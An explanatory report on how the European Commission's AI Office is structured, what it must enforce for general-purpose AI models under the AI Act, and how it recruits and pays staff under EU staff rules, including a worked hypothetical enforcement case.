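# Staffing the EU AI Office for general-purpose AI oversight, 2024 to 2026

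## What is the EU AI Office, and why does it sit inside the Commission?

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises companies providing general-purpose AI models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The Commission is the European Union's executive, and the Office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for communications networks, content and technology. The Commission created the Office in early 2024 to prepare for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and to help enforce it. Providers of general-purpose models have had obligations under that law since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

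The AI Office has no legal existence separate from the European Commission. Article 3 of the AI Act, in the Commission's online edition, defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats any reference to it as a reference to the Commission. The Commission is therefore responsible for any task the Act assigns to the Office, and the people who carry out that task are Commission employees, hired and paid under the EU's general staff rules.

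### The law and the models it covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning products that somebody uses for a purpose, and it sorts them by risk. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, and imposes transparency duties on others, including chatbots. National authorities enforce most of these rules, and each member state designs its own arrangements, which vary a good deal. *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, from the Blavatnik School of Government, reported that France planned to involve 14 separate bodies, while Poland had chosen one.

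The Commission's first draft of the Act did not include general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, links their later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI. The Act defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many downstream systems or applications. In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines that added an indicative numerical threshold. Under them, a model counts if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained at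 that scale, with another 126 possibly above the threshold.

A much smaller group of providers has extra duties because their models may pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's examples are lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and disinformation at scale. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts. Since capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times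 the figure in the guidelines. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider above that threshold may contest the presumption.

Training compute is a proxy for capability that becomes outdated over time. In December 2024 the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the threshold in the tens of millions of euros and described the developers of systemic-risk models as "a handful of companies". By April 2026 tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Experts and EU governments had urged it to update the figure, but it had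 not committed to doing so. The text of the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, days before enforcement began, still set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. Each additional model above the threshold adds to the Office's workload because somebody has to examine its systemic risks.

### An office older than its law

The Office predates the Act by several months. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on the law in December 2023. The Commission issued the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* the following month, before either side had formally adopted the text. The Decision took effect on 21 February 2024. The Commission acted early because, according to the recitals, preparation for "the forthcoming Regulation" should begin as soon as possible.

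The Decision places the Office in the administrative structure of DG CONNECT and under that department's annual management plan. Its tasks on GPAI are to develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating models, watch for unforeseen risks, investigate possible infringements and help prepare the Commission's decisions. Many of its other tasks have little to do with GPAI, such as drafting guidance on the rest of the Act, supporting regulatory sandboxes (supervised environments for testing AI systems) and running the secretariat of the AI Board, where the member states coordinate. The Office has also had a promotional mission from the start, because the Decision directs it to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and to contribute to the EU's competitiveness.

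The Decision also brought no new money. Under Article 8, DG CONNECT fills the posts for permanent officials with people already doing the work or redeployed from elsewhere in the department, "in the light of budgetary constraints". The administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding programme for digital technology, pays for other staff, such as fixed-term contract agents. The programme's AI strand covers the Office's operating costs.

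*Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024) draws on minutes of a meeting between the Commission and national diplomats held within a week of the Decision. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how the Commission would redistribute the money and wanted reassurance that the Office would have enough staff. France objected to the timing because the AI Act was not yet final. The Commission answered that it was not counting on additional financing within the EU's 2021–2027 long-term budget. It expected to need about 100 people, 20 of them from inside the Commission.

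The Decision partly addresses the governments' concern about money. They worried that the Office would take funds from Digital Europe's cybersecurity and supercomputing projects, but its operating costs come from money the programme had already set aside for AI. The Commission still had to recruit the other 80 people from elsewhere while, as Kroet noted, DG CONNECT was also hiring for a team of more than 100 to enforce the EU's new rules for online platforms.

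### Six units, two of them on GPAI oversight

For its first months the Office existed mainly on paper. On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced its structure, with effect from 16 June. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) described the change as a restructuring of DG CONNECT's existing Directorate A. Lucilla Sioli, who had been running the Commission's work on AI and digital industry, became head of the Office. Kroet's *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* (2024) reported five units, two advisers and a plan for 140 staff, more than half of whom the Commission had yet to recruit. *EU AI Office* (2024), from the civil-society group CAIDP Europe, applauded the timely start but regretted the lack of transparency around it.

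A sixth unit has since joined the original five. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page, in a version from May 2026 or later, lists them as follows:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science

Two of the Office's six units directly oversee GPAI models. The AI Safety unit, known internally as A.3, evaluates and tests them, especially those with systemic risk. Regulation and Compliance, or A.2, handles the legal side, and its staff are responsible for investigations and sanctions, according to TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?* A.2 also works to ensure that the whole Act is applied uniformly across the member states, so AI Safety is the only unit that works mainly on GPAI models. In June 2026 it had over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff, according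 to a parliamentary answer by Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Judging by their names, the other four units work on research, innovation policy and applications of AI. The OECD's catalogue of national and international AI policies lists developing the EU's AI Factories network among the Office's jobs. The Office's total headcount is therefore a poor measure of how many people supervise models.

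Leadership was thinnest in the same area. By mid-June 2024 the Commission had named heads for four of the five units, among them Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy at DG CONNECT, for Regulation and Compliance. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) listed the two vacancies as head of AI Safety and lead scientific adviser, the senior posts closest to the technical assessment of models. That month Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, would take over AI Safety, but he did not. The post stayed empty for a year and a half, until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, a digital policy official with two decades of experience, according to Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025).

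The adviser's post took longer still to fill and was vacant in December 2025. According to the job advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025), the adviser would lead the scientific approach to GPAI across the Office and focus on testing and evaluation with the safety unit. The post later went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the formal verification of autonomous systems (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

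### A directorate or an agency

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act left enforcement to national authorities, with a board to coordinate them. In the first half of 2023, Tudorache and his co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, proposed replacing the board with an AI Office, which PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook* described as "a little short of a new EU agency". It would have had its own legal personality, funding and staff, and answered to the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. DIGITAL SME's *The case for an EU AI Agency* welcomed the idea on behalf of small technology businesses, arguing that an agency would cope better with the technical difficulty of controlling AI. Some conservative members and national governments had resisted earlier versions of the proposal, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Looks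 To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments*.

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) records that Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to Digital Policy Alert, that text made the Office an independent body of the Union. Negotiators dropped the idea, and by January 2024 a leaked draft of the Commission's Decision put the Office inside the Commission, though Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* described its degree of autonomy as still under discussion. The final Decision left the Office very little autonomy by placing it under DG CONNECT's management plan.

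Speed was the clearest advantage of this arrangement. The Commission can reorganise its own departments by itself, and the Office legally existed four weeks after the Decision. An independent body founded by the AI Act, as Parliament wanted, could not have existed before August 2024, a year before the first GPAI obligations. It would then have needed a director, premises, a payroll, and its own budget in the middle of a seven-year financial plan. But the head start was less useful than it looks, because the Commission did not fill the top post in AI Safety until December 2025.

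Supporters of the Office also cite central enforcement as an advantage. A handful of companies sell the same models in all 27 member states, and few national regulators could each afford a team able to test them. Recital 148 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 64 AI Office* reproduces, refers to building up central expertise at Union level. This is a good reason to move oversight of GPAI models away from national authorities, but an agency would have centralised the work just as well. A directorate has the added advantage of being close to related powers. DG CONNECT also enforces the EU's rules for online platforms and digital markets, and the same company may well fall under several of these laws.

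Critics of placing the Office inside the Commission often point to hiring. In autumn 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blamed the Office's trouble recruiting specialists on slow procedures, rigid pay scales and the requirement of EU citizenship. It contrasted the Office with the UK's AI Security Institute, which the British government had freed from much of its bureaucracy. The comparison is a fair criticism of the staffing rules but a weaker argument for a separate agency. The British institute is itself part of a government department, and EU agencies generally hire under the same staff regulations as the Commission, so independence alone would not have raised salaries.

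Political pressure is the more serious objection. The Commission negotiates trade, courts investment and sets industrial policy, so its leaders can have reasons unrelated to the AI Act to be lenient or harsh with a provider. DG CONNECT faces the same tension internally. According to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* page, the department is committed both to making Europe "a leading continent in AI innovation" and to enforcing the rules on AI. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, warned in a 2026 policy brief that enforcement biased in either direction weakens the rules and distorts competition. It also asked whether the Commission should hand its powers under the AI Act and the two main platform laws to an independent agency. An agency could make a real difference here, unlike on pay, because its staff would not report to commissioners with a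 trade or industrial agenda.

*Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that when the Commission proposed giving the Office more AI systems to supervise, Italy, Germany and other member states asked to limit its new powers and exclude sensitive areas. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* shows that the Omnibus, the amending law that followed later in 2026, still gave the Office new enforcement powers.

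## What do the rules for general-purpose AI require the Office to do?

The AI Act puts most of its written duties on providers and leaves the Office to check whether they have met them. Article 88 (reproduced on the website *EU AI Act*) gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the GPAI rules and requires it to entrust that work to the Office. National authorities may ask the Commission to use these powers but cannot use them themselves, so no other authority can enforce the rules if the Office has nobody free to examine a model.

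### What providers must do, and from when

Article 53 applies to every GPAI provider. The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, current to 27 July 2026, contains four main duties:

- write technical documentation on the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and keep it up to date in case the Office or a national authority asks for it
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
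- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have opted out
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the Office's template

Providers of free and open-source models whose weights and architecture are public do not have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies, unless the model has systemic risk. All other providers have to hand over their technical documentation only on request. The Office therefore has to choose which providers to ask, and it needs staff who can judge whether an evaluation is thorough.

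Article 55 places further duties on providers of systemic-risk models. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, they must evaluate the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. A copy of the article by the German data-protection firm DATUREX adds that they must report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

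Judging this work takes several kinds of expertise because providers have to address such varied risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among them, besides chemical and biological dangers and loss of control. What counts as "state of the art" also changes, so the Office's staff have to follow the research as well as the law.

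Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, the voluntary route to showing compliance, but the Office still has to check that they comply. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity. Under Article 53, only a harmonised European standard does. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission then has to assess the provider's own method.

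The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the EU market on or after that day. The European Commission cites Article 113(b) of the Act for this date and Article 111(3) for older models. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter. This later deadline matters less as companies replace their old models, but the Office still has to establish when a model reached the market before it can enforce the duties against the provider.

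The Commission's enforcement powers began a year after the duties, before the detailed procedure for using some of them was in force. In December 2025, the Commission was still drafting that procedure, according to *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), is dated 20 July 2026, 13 days before the powers began. It entered into force eight days after they began, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), part of the non-profit's online collection of AI Act texts.

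| Date | What starts | Consequence for the Office |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers (Articles 53 and 55) for new models | It can ask providers to cooperate but cannot fine them |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus on AI | It has a wider remit over AI systems |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers over GPAI providers; transparency rules for AI systems | It can demand information and access, and the Commission can impose fines |
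| 10 August 2026 | Procedural rules for evaluations and fines | It has a detailed procedure to follow |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | It enforces the ban for systems in its remit |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for GPAI models on the market before August 2025 | It has more models to supervise |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as employment | It supervises the high-risk systems in its remit |

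### Information, access and corrective measures

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers, each backed by the threat of fines: the Office can demand documents, then test the model, then require changes. This fairly describes how a typical case might go, although the Act does not always require this order.

An information request takes the least work. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask for the documents that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request for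 information it needs for its own tasks. A lawyer can write most of the request, but someone with technical knowledge has to decide which test results to ask for and check whether any are missing from the reply.

Evaluating a model is a much larger job. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance if the answers to an information request were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. A systemic risk investigation doesn't require an earlier information request, so in a serious case the Office could go straight to testing. The Office must consult the AI Board in either case, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

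The Act mentions access to source code and access through an API, the interface through which other software sends queries to a model. The implementing regulation goes much further, allowing the Commission to demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and can make the provider switch off logging that would track the tests. Its decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit, and may set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Drafting such a decision requires knowing how AI companies run their models. Anyone who receives the weights of a leading model also has the difficult job of protecting them from theft.

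According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request mitigation only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Article 93 does not list Article 55, which contains the safety duties, among the provisions whose compliance the Commission can request directly. The Office therefore normally has to test a model, or find someone who can, before it can make the provider reduce a systemic risk, so a shortage of evaluators would limit this power more than any other.

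The Commission can act without a full evaluation in two ways. A provider may offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case without a formal finding against them. Somebody still has to judge whether the commitments are good enough and monitor them. The implementing regulation also permits interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement to impose these, meaning one that looks sound on the available evidence.

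### Fines, and the dispute over obstruction

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

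Commentators differ on the ceiling for obstruction. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that fail to answer an information request or refuse access to a model. The text of the Act contradicts this. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for a fine, all under the same ceiling of 3% or €15 million:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act
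- failing to answer an information request, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission requested
- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation

The lower figure probably comes from a separate provision, Article 99(5). According to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, that provision applies to misleading information given to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify products.

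For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine for refusing access is €300 million, compared with €100 million under the lower tier. Actual fines may well be smaller, because the Commission has to keep them proportionate. Still, the single ceiling helps an office with few technical staff, because showing that a company missed a deadline or withheld a document takes much less scientific work than showing that its assessment of biological risks was inadequate.

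### One model, from notification to fine

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €4 billion is training a model using 5 × 10^25 floating-point operations, five times the threshold for systemic risk. It plans to release the model in the EU in 2027.

The company must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. It does so, but argues that this particular model poses no systemic risk. Article 52 allows such arguments and requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. An evaluation engineer, who builds and runs tests of AI models, checks the company's figures and reasoning, and a lawyer drafts the answer. The Commission rejects the argument and adds the model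 to the list.

The Office then holds a technical compliance dialogue, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice". In its risk report, the company concludes that the model could not help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. A biology specialist at the Office notices that the tests covered little beyond textbook knowledge and asks for harder ones. The company promises to run them, then releases the model without sending any results.

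Three months later, an employee of the company reports through the Office's whistleblower tool that internal testers had got past the model's safeguards, and that the company left this out of its documentation. An investigator assembles the evidence and works out who knew what, and when. The Commission sends an Article 91 request for the complete test records. The lawyer checks that the request meets the formal requirements, while the engineer and the biologist specify which records the company must hand over. The company replies on time, but several weeks of results are missing.

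Because the information is insufficient, the Office has grounds for an evaluation. It consults the AI Board, and the Commission adopts a decision demanding access to the weights and a version of the model without safety filters. The engineer writes the technical terms and builds the tests. The biologist designs the tasks and judges whether the answers would help a real attacker. A cybersecurity specialist protects the weights and the results, and checks whether the company has secured the model as Article 55 requires.

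If the Office lacks one of these people, the Commission can find an outside expert by appointing a member of the Scientific Panel directly, using a list of experts drawn from an open call, or going through EU procurement. In each case, the Office's own staff still have to check the expert's security arrangements and independence, including any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. They also have to answer any objections the company raises to the expert.

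The tests confirm the employee's account. In a structured dialogue, the company offers to add a filter, but the engineer gets past it within a day. The Commission therefore requests stronger mitigation measures, and the company misses the deadline.

When the Commission opens proceedings that may end in a fine, most of the work passes to the lawyers and the investigator. They write the preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply. The company also has a right of access to the file, under detailed rules in the implementing regulation. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' business secrets removed, while its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file under confidentiality terms. Office staff have to manage this access document by document. If the company's reply disputes the test methods, the engineer and the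 biologist have to return to the case to answer it.

Finally, the Commission can impose a fine of up to €120 million. The company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Even this fairly simple case has needed a lawyer, an investigator, an evaluation engineer, a biologist and a cybersecurity specialist, some of them throughout. A second case at the same time, for instance about cyber offence, could share the legal staff but would need its own technical experts.

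### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The Omnibus did not change the GPAI timetable. Its amendments to Article 113 postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The legislators justified the delay by citing late technical standards and member states that had not yet set up their authorities. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

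The larger change for the Office concerns AI systems rather than models. Under the new Article 75, it is "exclusively competent" to supervise two groups of them:

- systems that run on a GPAI model from the same provider, or from another company in the same corporate group
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, or that are themselves such a service

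An AI company's chatbot running on its own model is an example of the first group. The original Act had already given the Office a role in supervising systems from the model's own provider. The Omnibus extended that role to corporate groups, added the large platforms and set out the Office's powers in much more detail.

National authorities keep oversight of some systems that would otherwise fall into the first group, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. They also remain responsible for companies that only use somebody else's system. The European Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts.

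The Office has stronger investigative powers over these systems than over the underlying models. Its officials may enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but Articles 91 to 93 don't let them inspect a model provider's premises. The Office can also impose daily penalty payments until a company cooperates, and recover its enforcement costs from companies that broke the rules. Under the tiers in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, fines for prohibited practices go up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. The 1% tier also applies here, to incorrect or misleading answers about AI systems. A company that misled the Office about both its chatbot and the model behind it could therefore face a different maximum fine for each.

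Supervising AI systems comes with more fixed obligations than overseeing GPAI models. Most of the powers over models are optional, since the Commission "may" request information and the Office "may" evaluate a model, so a short-staffed Office could use them less. But when a national authority gives good reasons to suspect that a system in the Office's remit breaks the rules, the Office must tell the authority within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. It also has to receive reports of serious incidents involving the high-risk systems it supervises. Some of those systems need an independent assessment before they go on sale, and the Office is responsible for this too, although notified bodies do the testing and the provider pays them. If staff are scarce, the Office is likely to put tasks with a deadline before optional work on models.

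The legislators recognised that the Office would need more people. A new paragraph in Article 64 entitles it to "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the EU's budget negotiations. Recital 29, which explains the law but does not bind the Commission, specifies that it should hire "a sufficient number of permanent personnel with in-depth competences and technical expertise".

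## Whom can the Office hire under EU staff rules, and on what terms?

The AI Office hires through the same channels as the rest of the Commission, so it could not design its own terms for AI specialists. A single EU regulation, adopted in 1962 and amended many times since, governs almost all of its staff. The regulation's Staff Regulations section covers permanent officials, and its Conditions of Employment of Other Servants (CEOS) section covers contracted staff, including most of the Office's technology specialists.

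### Four routes into the Commission

| Route | How people get in | How long they can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent official | Open competition, then a vacancy | Until retirement |
| Temporary agent | Application for a vacant post | In a 2025 AI Office vacancy, one to three years plus one extension of up to two |
| Contract agent under Article 3b of the CEOS | Computer-based test and interview | Up to six years in total |
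| Seconded national expert | Loan from another employer, usually a national administration | For the length of the secondment |

The European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) holds the competitions for permanent officials. Vinocur (2026) reported in *The EU weighs axing its exam board* that the last open round drew a record 174,922 applicants and proved "completely unmanageable". The Commission is considering major changes to EPSO as a result. Even a well-run mass exam would be poorly suited to finding a few dozen people who can test a language model for biological risks. EPSO also runs smaller competitions for specialists, but candidates who pass only join a reserve list and still need a department with a free post.

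The Commission can advertise a specific job for a temporary agent. In 2025 it advertised for a team leader in the Regulation and Compliance unit to supervise work on technical requirements for high-risk systems. The vacancy notice, the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), gave priority to existing officials and people who had already passed a competition. An outsider would have started at AD5, the lowest grade for administrators, unless a competition in the same field set a higher grade. The Commission could offer at most AD8, and only "under very exceptional circumstances". Applicants needed at least five years' experience in each of several areas of law and policy, and at least four years of leading or coordinating a team, so an experienced lawyer might well have had to accept a junior grade to lead the team.

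Seconded national experts stay on their home employer's payroll while the Commission pays them a daily allowance. They are well suited to work with national authorities, for example on the AI Board. But few governments have model evaluators to spare, so secondment is unlikely to supply many.

Hiring contract agents lets the Office avoid its main constraint, the number of posts. The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report* reports that the EU institutions have taken on more tasks without a matching increase in posts. They have filled the gap partly with fixed-term staff, whose share of the workforce rose from 28% in 2019 to 34% in 2023. The AI Office did the same. A temporary agent needs a vacant post, but the Office could pay contract agents from the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme. The European Commission describes contract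 agents as extra capacity "in specialised fields where an insufficient number of officials is available", and AI evaluation was such a field in 2024.

The European Court of Auditors' *EU Civil service* (2024) documents a significant increase in temporary staff across the institutions. Work may suffer when their contracts run out, which matters more for a regulator than for a department with a short-term project because a case against an AI company could last for years.

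### The July 2026 call, from application to first day

In July 2026, shortly before its enforcement powers began, the Commission opened a call for contract agents to join the Office's "enforcement team". The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 jobs during 2027, mainly in the AI Safety and the Regulation and Compliance units. The call covers technology specialists, legal officers and operations specialists in Function Group IV, the highest of the four contract-agent categories, and paralegals in Function Group III.

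None of these jobs is certain, because they depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop recruitment. The people hired will investigate some of the world's largest technology companies, and their formal contract type is "Contract Staff for auxiliary tasks".

Suppose a Portuguese machine-learning engineer at an AI company in Lisbon wants one of the jobs. The process goes roughly as follows:

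1. The engineer registers in EPSO's database by applying for at least one of its permanently open profiles for Function Group IV. DG CONNECT selects only people in this database.
2. By midday on 8 September 2026, the engineer also fills in a separate form for the AI Office and chooses one of the call's four profiles. "Technology Specialist" is the obvious one. It has ten sub-profiles, including AI safety, the security of model weights, computing infrastructure and forecasting.
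3. The engineer waits. Whenever a position becomes vacant, the Office searches its database of forms for the "best matches".
4. If the engineer is among them, the Office may send an invitation to EPSO's CAST test for contract staff, a set of computer-based multiple-choice tests. The engineer has to pass it before the Commission can hire them, but a pass does not guarantee an offer.
5. The Office interviews the engineer about the particular job. The interview can come before or after the test.
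6. The engineer proves EU citizenship, supplies character references and shows that they have completed any compulsory military service. They need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. Rules on conflicts of interest apply too, so shares in the Lisbon company could be a problem.
7. The engineer has a medical examination, signs a one-year contract and starts work in Brussels at some point in 2027.

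Most Europeans in this field can easily meet the language condition, since they already work in English alongside their mother tongue. The experience requirements are also fairly low. Legal officers need at least two years of relevant experience, or three if they have only a bachelor's degree. The call sets no minimum for technology specialists, which makes sense in a field where some of the best people are very young.

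The timetable leaves applicants unsure when they would start. Someone who met the September deadline could start as early as January 2027, just under four months later, or as late as December 2027, nearly 16 months later. The Office's first call gave a narrower start period. According to the University of Groningen's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office* (2024), which reproduces the Commission's announcement, applications closed on 27 March 2024, interviews were due in late spring and the first recruits could tentatively expect to start in autumn. As in 2026, contracts were for one year at first and six at most.

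### What the job pays

The 2026 call does not state a salary. A contract agent's basic pay comes from a table of grades and steps, which the EU updates every year. The starting grade depends largely on experience. The Commission adds allowances for family and for moving abroad.

Examples of monthly pay at an online session for applicants in March 2024 were about €4,000 for a junior candidate and about €6,500 for an experienced one with children. Job postings from 2025 showed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, according to Transformer. That was roughly €3,900 to €8,450 a month at the exchange rate of the time.

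Suppose the Portuguese engineer's basic salary is €5,000 a month, which is in the lower half of that range. The allowance for living abroad is 16% of the sum of basic salary and any family allowances. For a single engineer without children, it is €800, which brings gross pay to €5,800 a month, or €69,600 a year. A Belgian in the same job and grade would normally get €60,000 a year, because the allowance is for people who move to the country. An engineer with a partner and children could receive more than either, which helps explain the gap between the two examples from 2024.

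The EU deducts pension and health contributions from this amount, along with its own tax, which replaces national income tax on the salary. The tax rises in bands from 8% to 45%, but at €5,000 a month most of the taxable pay falls in the lower bands. The salary therefore compares better with private pay in Belgium or Germany after deductions than before them.

It is still far below what the leading AI companies pay. Transformer reported that technical staff there can easily earn seven-figure packages, and that a few have received hundreds of millions of dollars. A package of $1 million is about 12 times the engineer's gross pay. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, told the publication that the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with those of AI experts.

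### Rules, habits and the labour market

Applicants and commentators have blamed the Office's hiring difficulties on pay, citizenship requirements, national quotas, the Brussels location, short contracts and slow procedures. How much the Commission can do about each obstacle depends on its source. The Commission can change the staff rules only with the Parliament and the Council, but it can change its own practice alone. It has little influence over what AI companies pay.

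The salary table is set in law, and the Office cannot negotiate pay outside it. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, told Transformer that the scales leave little room to attract people from the private sector. Legal constraints also limit how far the institutions can reward their best performers with faster promotion, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors warns against risk of excessive use*. In the 2025 vacancy for a team leader, however, the Commission could offer one or two grades above the minimum in view of factors including "labour market conditions".

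More generous rules would not close the pay gap with the leading companies. Doubling the highest salary in the 2025 postings would give $240,000, less than a quarter of a $1 million package. Because of its salary table, the Office probably loses more candidates to employers that pay only moderately better, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which can pay more than ordinary civil-service rates.

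Article 82 of the CEOS requires contract agents to be nationals of a member state unless the authority that concludes their contracts authorises otherwise, and Article 12 contains a similar exception for temporary agents. The Commission could therefore hire a Canadian or Indian researcher without changing the law, but the Office does not appear to have done so. Both the 2024 and the 2026 calls list EU citizenship as a requirement without mentioning the exception, so a non-EU researcher who reads them would reasonably conclude that applying is pointless.

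How much the nationality condition limits the Office's hiring depends on how many suitable Europeans there are. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that "the pool of European nationality AI talent is very small", even if the Office had the capacity to hire more people. Europeans who work in London or San Francisco can apply, since the condition does not concern residence, but many of them moved for higher pay and would have to give it up. The condition thus makes the pay problem worse, because it limits the Office to a small group of people whom other employers also want, and the Office cannot outbid those employers.

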